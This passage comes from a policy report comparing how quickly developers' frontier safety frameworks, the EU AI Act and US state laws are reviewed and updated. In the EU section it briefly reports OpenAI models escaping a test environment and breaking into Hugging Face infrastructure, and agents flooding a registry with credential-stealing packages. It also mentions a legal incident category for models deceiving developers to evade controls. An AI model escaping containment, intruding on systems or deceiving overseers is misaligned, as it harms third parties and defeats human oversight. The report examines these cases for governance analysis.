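| Anthropic | Risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks | Risk Report every 3–6 months; compliance review about once a year |
| OpenAI | Tests before release | Updated model report if the grounds for accepting the risk have materially weakened, for example after a serious incident | Decision every 6 months on whether to update reports on the most capable models; review of the framework at least every 12 months |
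| Google DeepMind | Full assessment before a new model's first external release | New assessment if a later version is materially more capable and this could undermine the case for accepting the risk | "Periodic" review of the framework |

OpenAI's six-month deadline only requires it to decide whether to publish an updated report. It can choose not to if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it considers the model similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models frequently could often use the last exception.

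Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company may test more often if progress is reducing the safety margin. This sensibly ties the testing interval to how close a model is to a critical level. But the framework gives no figure for the margin, and "may" leaves the extra tests to Google DeepMind's discretion.

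In practice, a developer can report much faster than any of these schedules require. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had critical hacking abilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests and expert assessments over the previous few days. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. If it had waited for confirmation before reporting, the public would have heard more than three weeks later.

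### How often the frameworks themselves change

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, or about one a month after the February rewrite. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its policy since May 2024, roughly seven to nine months apart, according to *The Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was 16 months old when the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

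Anthropic's record on response lag looks excellent, but its rules change so often that it is hard to compare one report with the next. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has five headings for policy changes since the previous report, two of which concern the thresholds Anthropic uses to judge its models.

Whether a revision improves a framework depends on what changed, which can be hard to find out. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven of the developers had issued at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions, counting a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company. Zhu then checked whether the developer's own changelog or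 announcement disclosed each material change.

Eight of the pairs came with such an account. The developers clearly announced 140 of the 392 material changes in these pairs. They mentioned another 134 only in general terms, for example by describing safeguard requirements as "less prescriptive" in a changelog, and left out the other 118. Zhu's headline figure, that 64% of changes are silent, combines the last two groups. If "silent" covers only the changes left out altogether, the figure is 30%.

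Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Zhu counts 306 such changes across all twelve pairs, of which 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. That share excludes 173 entirely new commitments. If each of these counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Developers failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs.

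Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit, but it did not publish one for its largest revision, the February 2026 rewrite. Zhu found 86 material changes in that rewrite, of which 56 were weakenings, 4 were strengthenings and 26 were additions. In the one revision with a marked-up copy that Zhu traced in full, the copy showed all five material changes, but Anthropic's accompanying prose notes did not clearly identify two of them.

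These counts involve a lot of judgement. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the rows, and no second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models re-coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was clearly announced or only hinted at, but the main results moved by only a few points. I would trust the direction of the findings more than the exact percentages.

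*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers the same twelve developers, but mostly only one version of each framework. The researchers, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored every framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not only the result of an unrealistic standard. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may be more or less than what they do. SaferAI helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

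Seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on the criterion for how often they promise to test. Anthropic scored 100% because it specified both a time interval, which was six months by then, and a compute trigger. Naver, the South Korean internet company, scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, so the criterion evidently rewards a complete specification more than a short interval. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and the February 2026 rewrite removed the clause that earned full marks.

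### Learning or loosening?

Developers usually say their revisions reflect what they have learned. Nobody had written a frontier safety framework before 2023, and a company that never revised its first attempt would keep its early mistakes. Critics suspect that companies keep a commitment while it requires no sacrifice and loosen it when it is about to restrict them.

The main test case is the February 2026 rewrite, in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, set out the company's two main reasons. A developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals, and a rule that attaches severe consequences to a test result gives the company a reason not to declare that result. The second reason bears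 directly on testing intervals, because frequent tests are of little use if the people running them have a strong reason to avoid a bad result.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep, and they value the new Risk Reports. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other developers will loosen their commitments too without adding the same transparency. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It has since paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), though it had dropped the old commitment by then.

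The timing of some revisions supports the critics' case. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later the rewrite removed the threshold and the requirement. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds in the company's draft framework, and that the final version in August no longer contained them. Zhu found no published explanation for any of xAI's revisions.

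Other revisions better fit the idea of learning. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes an update that tracks some risks earlier and raises a security standard, and Zhu counts more strengthenings than weakenings in that revision. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews. In July it narrowed its new threshold for AI research, which looks like loosening, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had determined that it met the threshold anyway.

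Timing alone can't settle the question, because a company learns most about a rule just before it takes effect. Zhu's finding that changelogs omit weakenings more often than strengthenings is harder to explain as learning. If developers were only forgetful, they should omit both about equally often. Zhu does not infer intent, and notes that people who write changelogs may just be more eager to describe what they have added.

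Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it loosens or tightens a commitment, which would let outsiders judge each revision. But the revision would often already be in force, since Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A waiting period only for changes that loosen a commitment would give outsiders time to object, while still letting a developer tighten its commitments quickly in response to a new danger.

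## How does the EU AI Act keep itself up to date?

The AI Act is much harder to revise than a developer's safety policy. Changing it normally requires a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. After advances in AI made their first draft outdated, the drafters gave the Commission power to update some parts of the Act by itself.

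### Redesign before adoption

The Commission's April 2021 proposal would have set duties for AI systems according to their use. Software that screens job applicants would have faced strict ones, and a spam filter hardly any. A general-purpose model fits poorly into that scheme, because one customer may use it for medical advice and another for writing poems.

In Uuk's account, negotiators had begun to close the gap before ChatGPT appeared, and its release sped them up. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France took up the idea when it held the chair in 2022. By late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, the member states had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. The Parliament proposed a tiered regime for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators merged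 the two positions that December. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 with a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* that the original approach "collapsed", and that technology can break the structure of any regulation, however broad its wording. He also argues that the repair worked only because the law was unfinished. If the EU had adopted the Act before November 2022, it would have had a binding law built on the wrong categories.

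Uuk's dates weaken the claim that ChatGPT surprised the negotiators, since the Council had started working on the gap a year earlier. They don't affect Schrepel's main point, because all those steps happened while the text was still being negotiated. What has happened to the Act since June 2024 is a better test of that point.

### What the Commission can change by itself

Amending the Act generally requires the legislative procedure (European Commission, 2025). The main exception is the delegated act, which the Commission can use to amend less essential parts of a law if that law gives it the power to do so. Once the Commission has notified the Parliament and the Council of a delegated act, they have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the change enters into force.

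The power runs for five years from August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, contains these terms.

The review dates are in *Article 112*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Combined with the list of provisions open to delegated acts, they give this picture:

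| Part of the Act | Scheduled review | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Every year | Legislation |
| High-risk uses within eight listed areas, such as employment and law enforcement | Every year | Delegated act |
| The eight areas themselves | By August 2028, then every four years | Legislation |
| Transparency duties; supervision and governance | By August 2028, then every four years | Legislation |
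| Compute threshold for general-purpose models | None of its own | Delegated act |
| The Act as a whole, including its definitions | By August 2029, then every four years | Mostly legislation |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | "Regular" monitoring, with no set interval | A new version of the code |

Each year, the Commission reviews the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but it can change only the high-risk list itself. If it finds another practice that ought to be illegal, it can only ask the legislators to ban it. The European Commission's first yearly review, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), describes the limits on changing the high-risk list. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already on the list. To delete a use, the Commission must show that the use no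 longer poses a high risk and that deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the developer must then test it, secure it and report serious incidents. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the Commission to amend this compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but it sets no date for checking the threshold and no measurement that would show a change is due. The Commission says the AI Office monitors developments continuously, and the Commission could also add further thresholds. But the first scheduled review that must cover the threshold is the evaluation of the whole Act in 2029, and the figure was still 10²⁵ in the text of 27 July 2026.

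A fixed computation threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will exceed it with models well behind the frontier. As training methods improve, models below the threshold will match those above it. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's threshold model with a ninth of the computation after two years. The Commission can address this second problem by designating a single model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, number of users or access to tools, without first changing the threshold.

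### Alerts and codes

Designation can start with the Act's scientific panel, for which the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of the members to support an alert, which means at least 31 of the 60. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but *Article 90*, in the European Commission's edition, does not oblige it to. At most, an alert triggers a review of one model, which may bring that model under stricter duties without changing the duties themselves.

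The code of practice comes closer to updating the duties themselves. The Act states in broad terms what developers of general-purpose models must do, and the code fills in the detail. It was published in July 2025, after nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft it. Uuk values it as a way to update expectations without amending the law. The Digital Omnibus has since removed the Commission's power to give such codes formal legal approval. The Commission now publishes its own assessment of whether a code is adequate, so revising a code should take one fewer step.

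The code's weakness is that it is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example of how far this kind of updating can go. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but its drafters wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on models. The definition covers death and serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody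 was hurt and nothing was physically damaged, so on a literal reading of the definition, OpenAI may have had nothing to report.

The Commission had already tried to fill this gap. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and so does the code. OpenAI, which has signed the code, reported the break-in to the AI Office. But it did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and the Digital Omnibus amended other definitions in the Act but not this one.

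### Duties to review, discretion to revise

The same mixture of firm review dates and optional follow-up runs through other recent EU laws. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, compared eight digital laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024, on subjects from online platforms to computer chips. He read each against fourteen criteria in four groups. Three concern monitoring, such as whether regulators must collect data on a law's effects. Three concern what sets off a revision, four concern how the law can change and in which direction, and four concern who learns from experience and who is consulted. His main counts are:

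- About three-quarters of the laws require some collection of data on their effects. Only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms.
- Six laws use phrases such as "where appropriate", which let the Commission decide whether a review leads to anything.
- Only the AI Act and the Chips Act set concrete indicators for judging how well the law works.
- In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. (Schrepel would let national authorities and other bodies do so too.)

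Reviews typically take place every three to five years. The AI Act does better than most other laws because it has yearly reviews, and because an AI Office, a board of member states and an advisory forum feed experience back to the Commission. Schrepel still finds the Act better at detecting change than at responding to it.

All of this rests on one author's reading of legal texts, and some of the readings are doubtful. Schrepel writes that under Article 112(10) the Commission "may" propose revisions, rather than "shall", but the official wording is "shall, if necessary". He also writes that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them, whereas the European Commission describes the conditions for removing them. He is arguably too generous about indicators. He credits the AI Act with requiring the AI Office to develop a method for evaluating risk, but the Act contains no figure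 that would trigger a revision.

The central finding still holds after these corrections, because the Commission also decides what is "necessary". But the finding partly reflects the EU's treaties rather than these laws. The treaties give the Commission a near-monopoly on proposing legislation, so drafters who wanted to let several bodies start a legislative revision would have had little room to do so. The scores also describe what the laws provide for, which may differ from what officials do, as McCray and colleagues found with American promises to review rules.

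### The first yearly review

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Commission must assess the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses once a year after that. It issued its first report on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force.

The report drew on three sources, the newest of which was ten months old when it came out. The Commission consulted the member states in May and June 2025 and held a public consultation that closed on 18 July 2025 with 547 responses. It also reviewed 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). At the 131-day rate, the time horizon grows about fivefold in ten months. That overstates how out of date the report was, since most of the harms it discusses depend more on how many people use ordinary models than on what the best models can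 do.

The Commission judged that almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or were covered well enough by other EU laws. It picked out about 30% for closer study. It used these and the consultation to draw up a long list of matters to watch, including therapy chatbots, AI companions, addictive design and AI used in debt collection. One member state had suggested banning AI intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover this and added it to the list as well.

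It found one probable gap. The Act did not prohibit AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. The Commission had concluded that the existing ban on manipulative AI couldn't apply, because these systems do not manipulate the victim into doing anything.

Otherwise, the answer was that it was too early to tell. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the prohibitions and pointed out that enforcement had not begun. The high-risk duties did not apply yet, so nobody had experience of them. This was a fair answer, but it shows a difficulty in reviewing a law that takes effect in stages. Reviewers can only learn from rules that are in operation, so postponing the start date prolongs the period in which they have little evidence.

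The duties for high-risk uses on the list that the Commission reviews each year have been delayed until December 2027, so there won't be a full year of experience with them until December 2028. The yearly reviews continue only while the Commission has the power to adopt delegated acts, and the first term of that power ends in August 2029. The power will be renewed by default, but if it isn't, at most one review is likely to have a full year of experience to draw on.

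### The Digital Omnibus

The delay came from the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 and which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal amendment of the Act. The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties for stand-alone systems will start six years and eight months after the Commission proposed them.

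The legislators' reason was that the technical standards describing how companies can comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what the law required, at greater cost and with uneven results.

The Commission had proposed that the duties for stand-alone systems start six months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The Parliament and the Council removed this condition and made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date. Companies can plan for a known date, but the duties can't start sooner if the standards are ready early.

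The postponement also enlarges an exemption. If a type of high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, it does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A company that sells its first unit in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the duties, unless it is intended for public authorities. For products that rarely change, the rules may take effect much later than the official date. The exemption may matter less for AI software, which usually changes often.

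The Omnibus loosened the Act, but it also banned the AI systems that the yearly review identified as a gap, starting on 2 December 2026. The review deserves little credit for these bans. *EU AI Omnibus*, published by itcko, reports that the Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on 7 May, and according to Tech Jack Solutions, the deal already included a ban on "nudification" apps. The Commission published its review, which was supposed to inform that decision, thirteen days later, though its staff may have shared their findings with the negotiators earlier.

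This record complicates Schrepel's argument that the law would be difficult to change once adopted. The EU amended the Act in just over eight months, compared with more than three years to pass the original, and added a prohibition that no delegated act could have introduced. A delegated act would not necessarily have been much faster, because the Commission has to prepare it and the objection period alone can last six months. Schrepel describes that process as slow and often politicised.

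Future amendments may not pass this quickly. The legislators had a deadline, since the duties for stand-alone systems would have started on 2 August, and the Omnibus entered into force only six days before. They also had a bill open already. They added the ban on nudification apps, like the chapter on general-purpose models, to a text that was still under negotiation. An urgent change that comes up when no bill is open would have to wait for the Commission to propose one. The Omnibus was also a modest change, which moved dates and added to a list. Legislators have not yet had to replace the basic categories of the adopted Act, as negotiators did with the draft.

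Enforcement may give later reviews more evidence. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require safeguards or withdrawal from the market, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. National authorities also received powers on 2 August 2026, but in practice a country can begin enforcement only once it has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

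### Legal certainty

Many lawyers would object to making any of this faster on grounds of legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to find out in advance what the law requires of them. If officials could revise a company's duties whenever the technology changed, the company could not sensibly plan a product that takes years to develop, and officials could more easily treat firms arbitrarily. Small firms would suffer most because they have no legal department to track the changes.

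Schrepel accepts that constant change would be harmful, but denies that legal certainty requires rules to stay the same. He points out that the EU's Court of Justice asks whether people can know the extent of their obligations, and they can know this even if a rule changes. The way it changes has to be predictable. A law can specify when reviews will happen, which measurements will trigger them and what procedure will follow. Outdated rules are also harmful, because companies pay for precautions that no longer serve a purpose and have to guess which provisions the authorities still care about. For small firms, he suggests exemptions, simpler forms and longer transition periods.

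This addresses the worry about arbitrary officials better than the worry about planning. A company developing hiring software can learn from Article 112 that the Commission will review its category every year, but not whether the category will still be there afterwards. Notice, the time between the final text of a rule and the date the company has to comply, does help it plan. But notice is part of the response lag, so each month of it keeps the old rule in force for another month.

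The Omnibus suggests that slow procedures don't guarantee certainty either. Companies knew from May that a postponement was likely, but the amending law was published only on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems. The legislators cited legal certainty as the reason it took effect after three days instead of the usual longer wait. Companies that prepared on time spent money more than a year before they needed to, which gives them a reason to wait when the next deadline approaches.

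## What deadlines do US laws and commitments set?

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, so the binding deadlines for frontier developers come mainly from three states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers have until January 2028 to publish safety frameworks and arrange audits.

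The three laws cover the same companies. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "frontier developer" is a company that trains one, and it is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but most other duties apply only to large ones.

| Duty | Who reports to whom | California | New York | Illinois |
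|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developer to a suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Other critical safety incident | Frontier developer to the state office | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Frontier developer to the public | By release | By release | By release |
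| Material change to the safety framework, with a justification | Large developer to the public | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Large developer to the state office | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every 3 months, or another schedule the office agrees to | Every 3 months, or another schedule the agency agrees to |
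| Progress on an employee's internal warning | Large developer to the employee, and to its own directors | Monthly to the employee, quarterly to directors | None | Monthly to the employee, quarterly to directors |
| Review of the framework | Large developer, internally | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
| Compliance audit | Outside auditor to the large developer, which publishes it within 30 days | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
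| Statement of ownership and contacts | Large developer to the state office | None | Every 2 years | Yearly |
| Report on incidents | State office to the legislature and governor | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |
| Report on whistleblowers' disclosures | Attorney General to the legislature and governor | Yearly from 2027 | None | None |
| Recommended changes to the law | State agency to the legislature | Yearly from 2027, on three definitions | Yearly from 2028, on any part | Yearly from 2029, on any part |

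Developers must send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the state's Attorney General in Illinois.

### Hours and days for incidents

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, but when the period begins may matter more than its length. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait for its investigation to finish. The gap between suspicion and confirmation can be long, as it was with the hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra.

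The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow in all three states. It covers four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

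Under the first item, thieves could copy the weights of the world's most capable model without triggering a reporting deadline, if nobody was hurt. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face probably falls outside the list too, unless OpenAI's models deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes. SB 53 defines the term separately in its whistleblower and incident-reporting chapters, and only the whistleblower definition includes weight theft that damages property.

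### Months for risk assessments

Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models in-house, for example to write code or do research, and send the state a summary "every three months" or on another reasonable schedule. A California developer can choose a longer interval by informing the Office of Emergency Services, but developers in New York and Illinois need their state agency's agreement.

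The laws set how often developers must report summaries, but not how often they must do the assessments. Each developer sets its own testing interval in its safety framework, so one that tests its internal models twice a year has nothing new to report in two of the four quarters.

However, all three states can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, once purely voluntary, is therefore arguably enforceable in California. A $1 million penalty is small for a company of this size, at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

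A company can also escape a commitment by changing it. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give notice first, so a weaker rule can be in force for a month before the public learns of it. The laws don't specify how detailed the justification must be. Zhu's study of framework revisions found that companies often omit material changes from their own accounts or only hint at them, and such an account might satisfy the 30-day rule.

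Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that New York's bill began with a similar requirement but lost it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added an audit requirement to their bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

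### A year or more for the law itself

Revising the laws' definitions is the slowest step. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department then sends recommendations to the Legislature but cannot change the definitions itself.

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a developer releases a model that matches the best in the world but was trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations.

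| Step | Earliest likely date | Months since release |
|---|---|---|
| The department recommends a new threshold | 1 January 2028 | 11 |
| The Legislature passes an amendment and the governor signs it | September 2028 | 19 |
| The amendment takes effect | 1 January 2029 | 23 |

If the time horizon doubled every 131 days, it would grow about 40-fold in those 23 months. The Legislature could act without waiting for the department, and an urgency bill passed by a two-thirds vote could take effect immediately. But if legislators follow the ordinary timetable, cutting the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours would save less than two weeks in a process that takes almost two years.

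The 24-hour deadline applies only to incidents involving a frontier model, so until the definition changes, the developer in this example would not have to report an incident with its new model at all. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

The revenue test adds another delay. Because the test is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year, a company whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 counts as a large developer only from January 2028. For those nine months, it can train and use frontier models without publishing a framework or sending summaries to the state.

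State legislatures can act quickly, and once the governor and legislators agree on a law, most of the delay can come from implementation. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed changes to New York's RAISE Act with legislators when she signed the original in December 2025. The bill rewriting the Act reached the state Senate on 8 January 2026, and she signed it eleven weeks later, on 27 March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new text takes effect nine months after that. In Illinois, nearly eighteen months separate the governor's signature from the first framework and audit duties.

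### Who should update the definitions?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring openness from developers, because AI moves too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The state laws partly take this approach by requiring developers to publish and follow a framework without specifying its tests, so a developer can adopt a better test without a change to the law. The laws' definitions lack this flexibility because they contain fixed numbers.

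In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one the state later enacted, and commissioned a group of experts to study frontier AI policy. Before the later bill became law, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that lawmakers provide ways to adapt thresholds over time, including changing the number and replacing the measure itself if it stops working.

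The Institute for Law & AI made the advice more concrete in its comments on the working group's draft, recommending that a law state the purpose of each definition, require periodic review, and assign the review to a body capable of doing it. Without a stated purpose, an official who wants to change the 10²⁶ threshold has no guide to what the new number should achieve, and a court has no standard for judging it. If no review is scheduled, the number may stay in place because nobody is responsible for looking at it. A reviewer that lacks expertise or legal power may notice that a definition is out of date but be unable to fix it.

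SB 53 meets the first two conditions. It states the purpose of its terms (for example, "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development") and sets a yearly review. It only partly meets the last condition, because the updater it names can only recommend changes.

New York's and Illinois's laws are vaguer. They require agencies' yearly reports to include recommended updates to the law, "if any", so an agency need not consider whether 10²⁶ still makes sense. But the agencies may recommend changes to any part of the law, whereas California's yearly review excludes the definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk", which determine which incidents developers report. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, would have required the state's Department of Innovation and Technology to review definitions and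 standards, but SB 315 has no such clause.

New York's office can, without the legislature, make rules to implement the Act, and it may consider requiring further reports, for example on what a developer did after an incident. It could therefore change what developers disclose fairly quickly. Changing which developers the law covers would be harder, because the 10²⁶ threshold and the $500 million limit are in the statute.

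There is a case for legislators keeping control of those numbers. The numbers determine which companies bear legal duties and face penalties, and elected politicians are easier to hold to account for that than an agency. Companies also want to know in advance how the law will apply to them. Hochul objected to the original RAISE Act because it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

SB 53 addresses the same concern by requiring the department to consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour compute thresholds, because a developer knows roughly how much computation it has planned but learns what a model can do only after training it. However, a compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve, as the EU's does. A purpose clause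 gives some protection against an agency that goes too far, and a legislature could also let the agency adjust the threshold only within a set range.

In the example above, if the department could change the threshold after six months of consultation, the new figure would take effect in July 2028 instead of January 2029. If the department also reviewed the definitions every six months, it could finish by January 2028, a year earlier than under the present system.

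### Federal deadlines

The federal government has acted faster than the states, but mostly through voluntary arrangements. CSIS says that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. The executive order that followed in June only set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government early access to their models.

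On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A federal task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, which cover four of the Accord's central goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

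Each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

The Accord's first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, while Illinois developers have almost eighteen months before their audit duty begins. But the Accord is not binding, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The companies must also choose their auditors a month before the control standards are due, so an auditor hired on time could have little to measure the company against.

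Several proposals would put federal deadlines into law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the most detailed on timing. It borrows from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which file quarterly reports and separate notices of important events. AI developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and would have four business days to report any material change that occurred between reports.

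The reports would rely on figures an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of AI-produced work that a human reviews. ARI singles out research automation because it could speed up progress in every other area of risk, making the government's review cycle too slow to keep up.

Senior officials could order a developer to halt training or withdraw a model in response to a sudden danger. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI contrasts this with present practice, writing that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. Informal intervention can be very quick, but developers can't predict what will provoke it.

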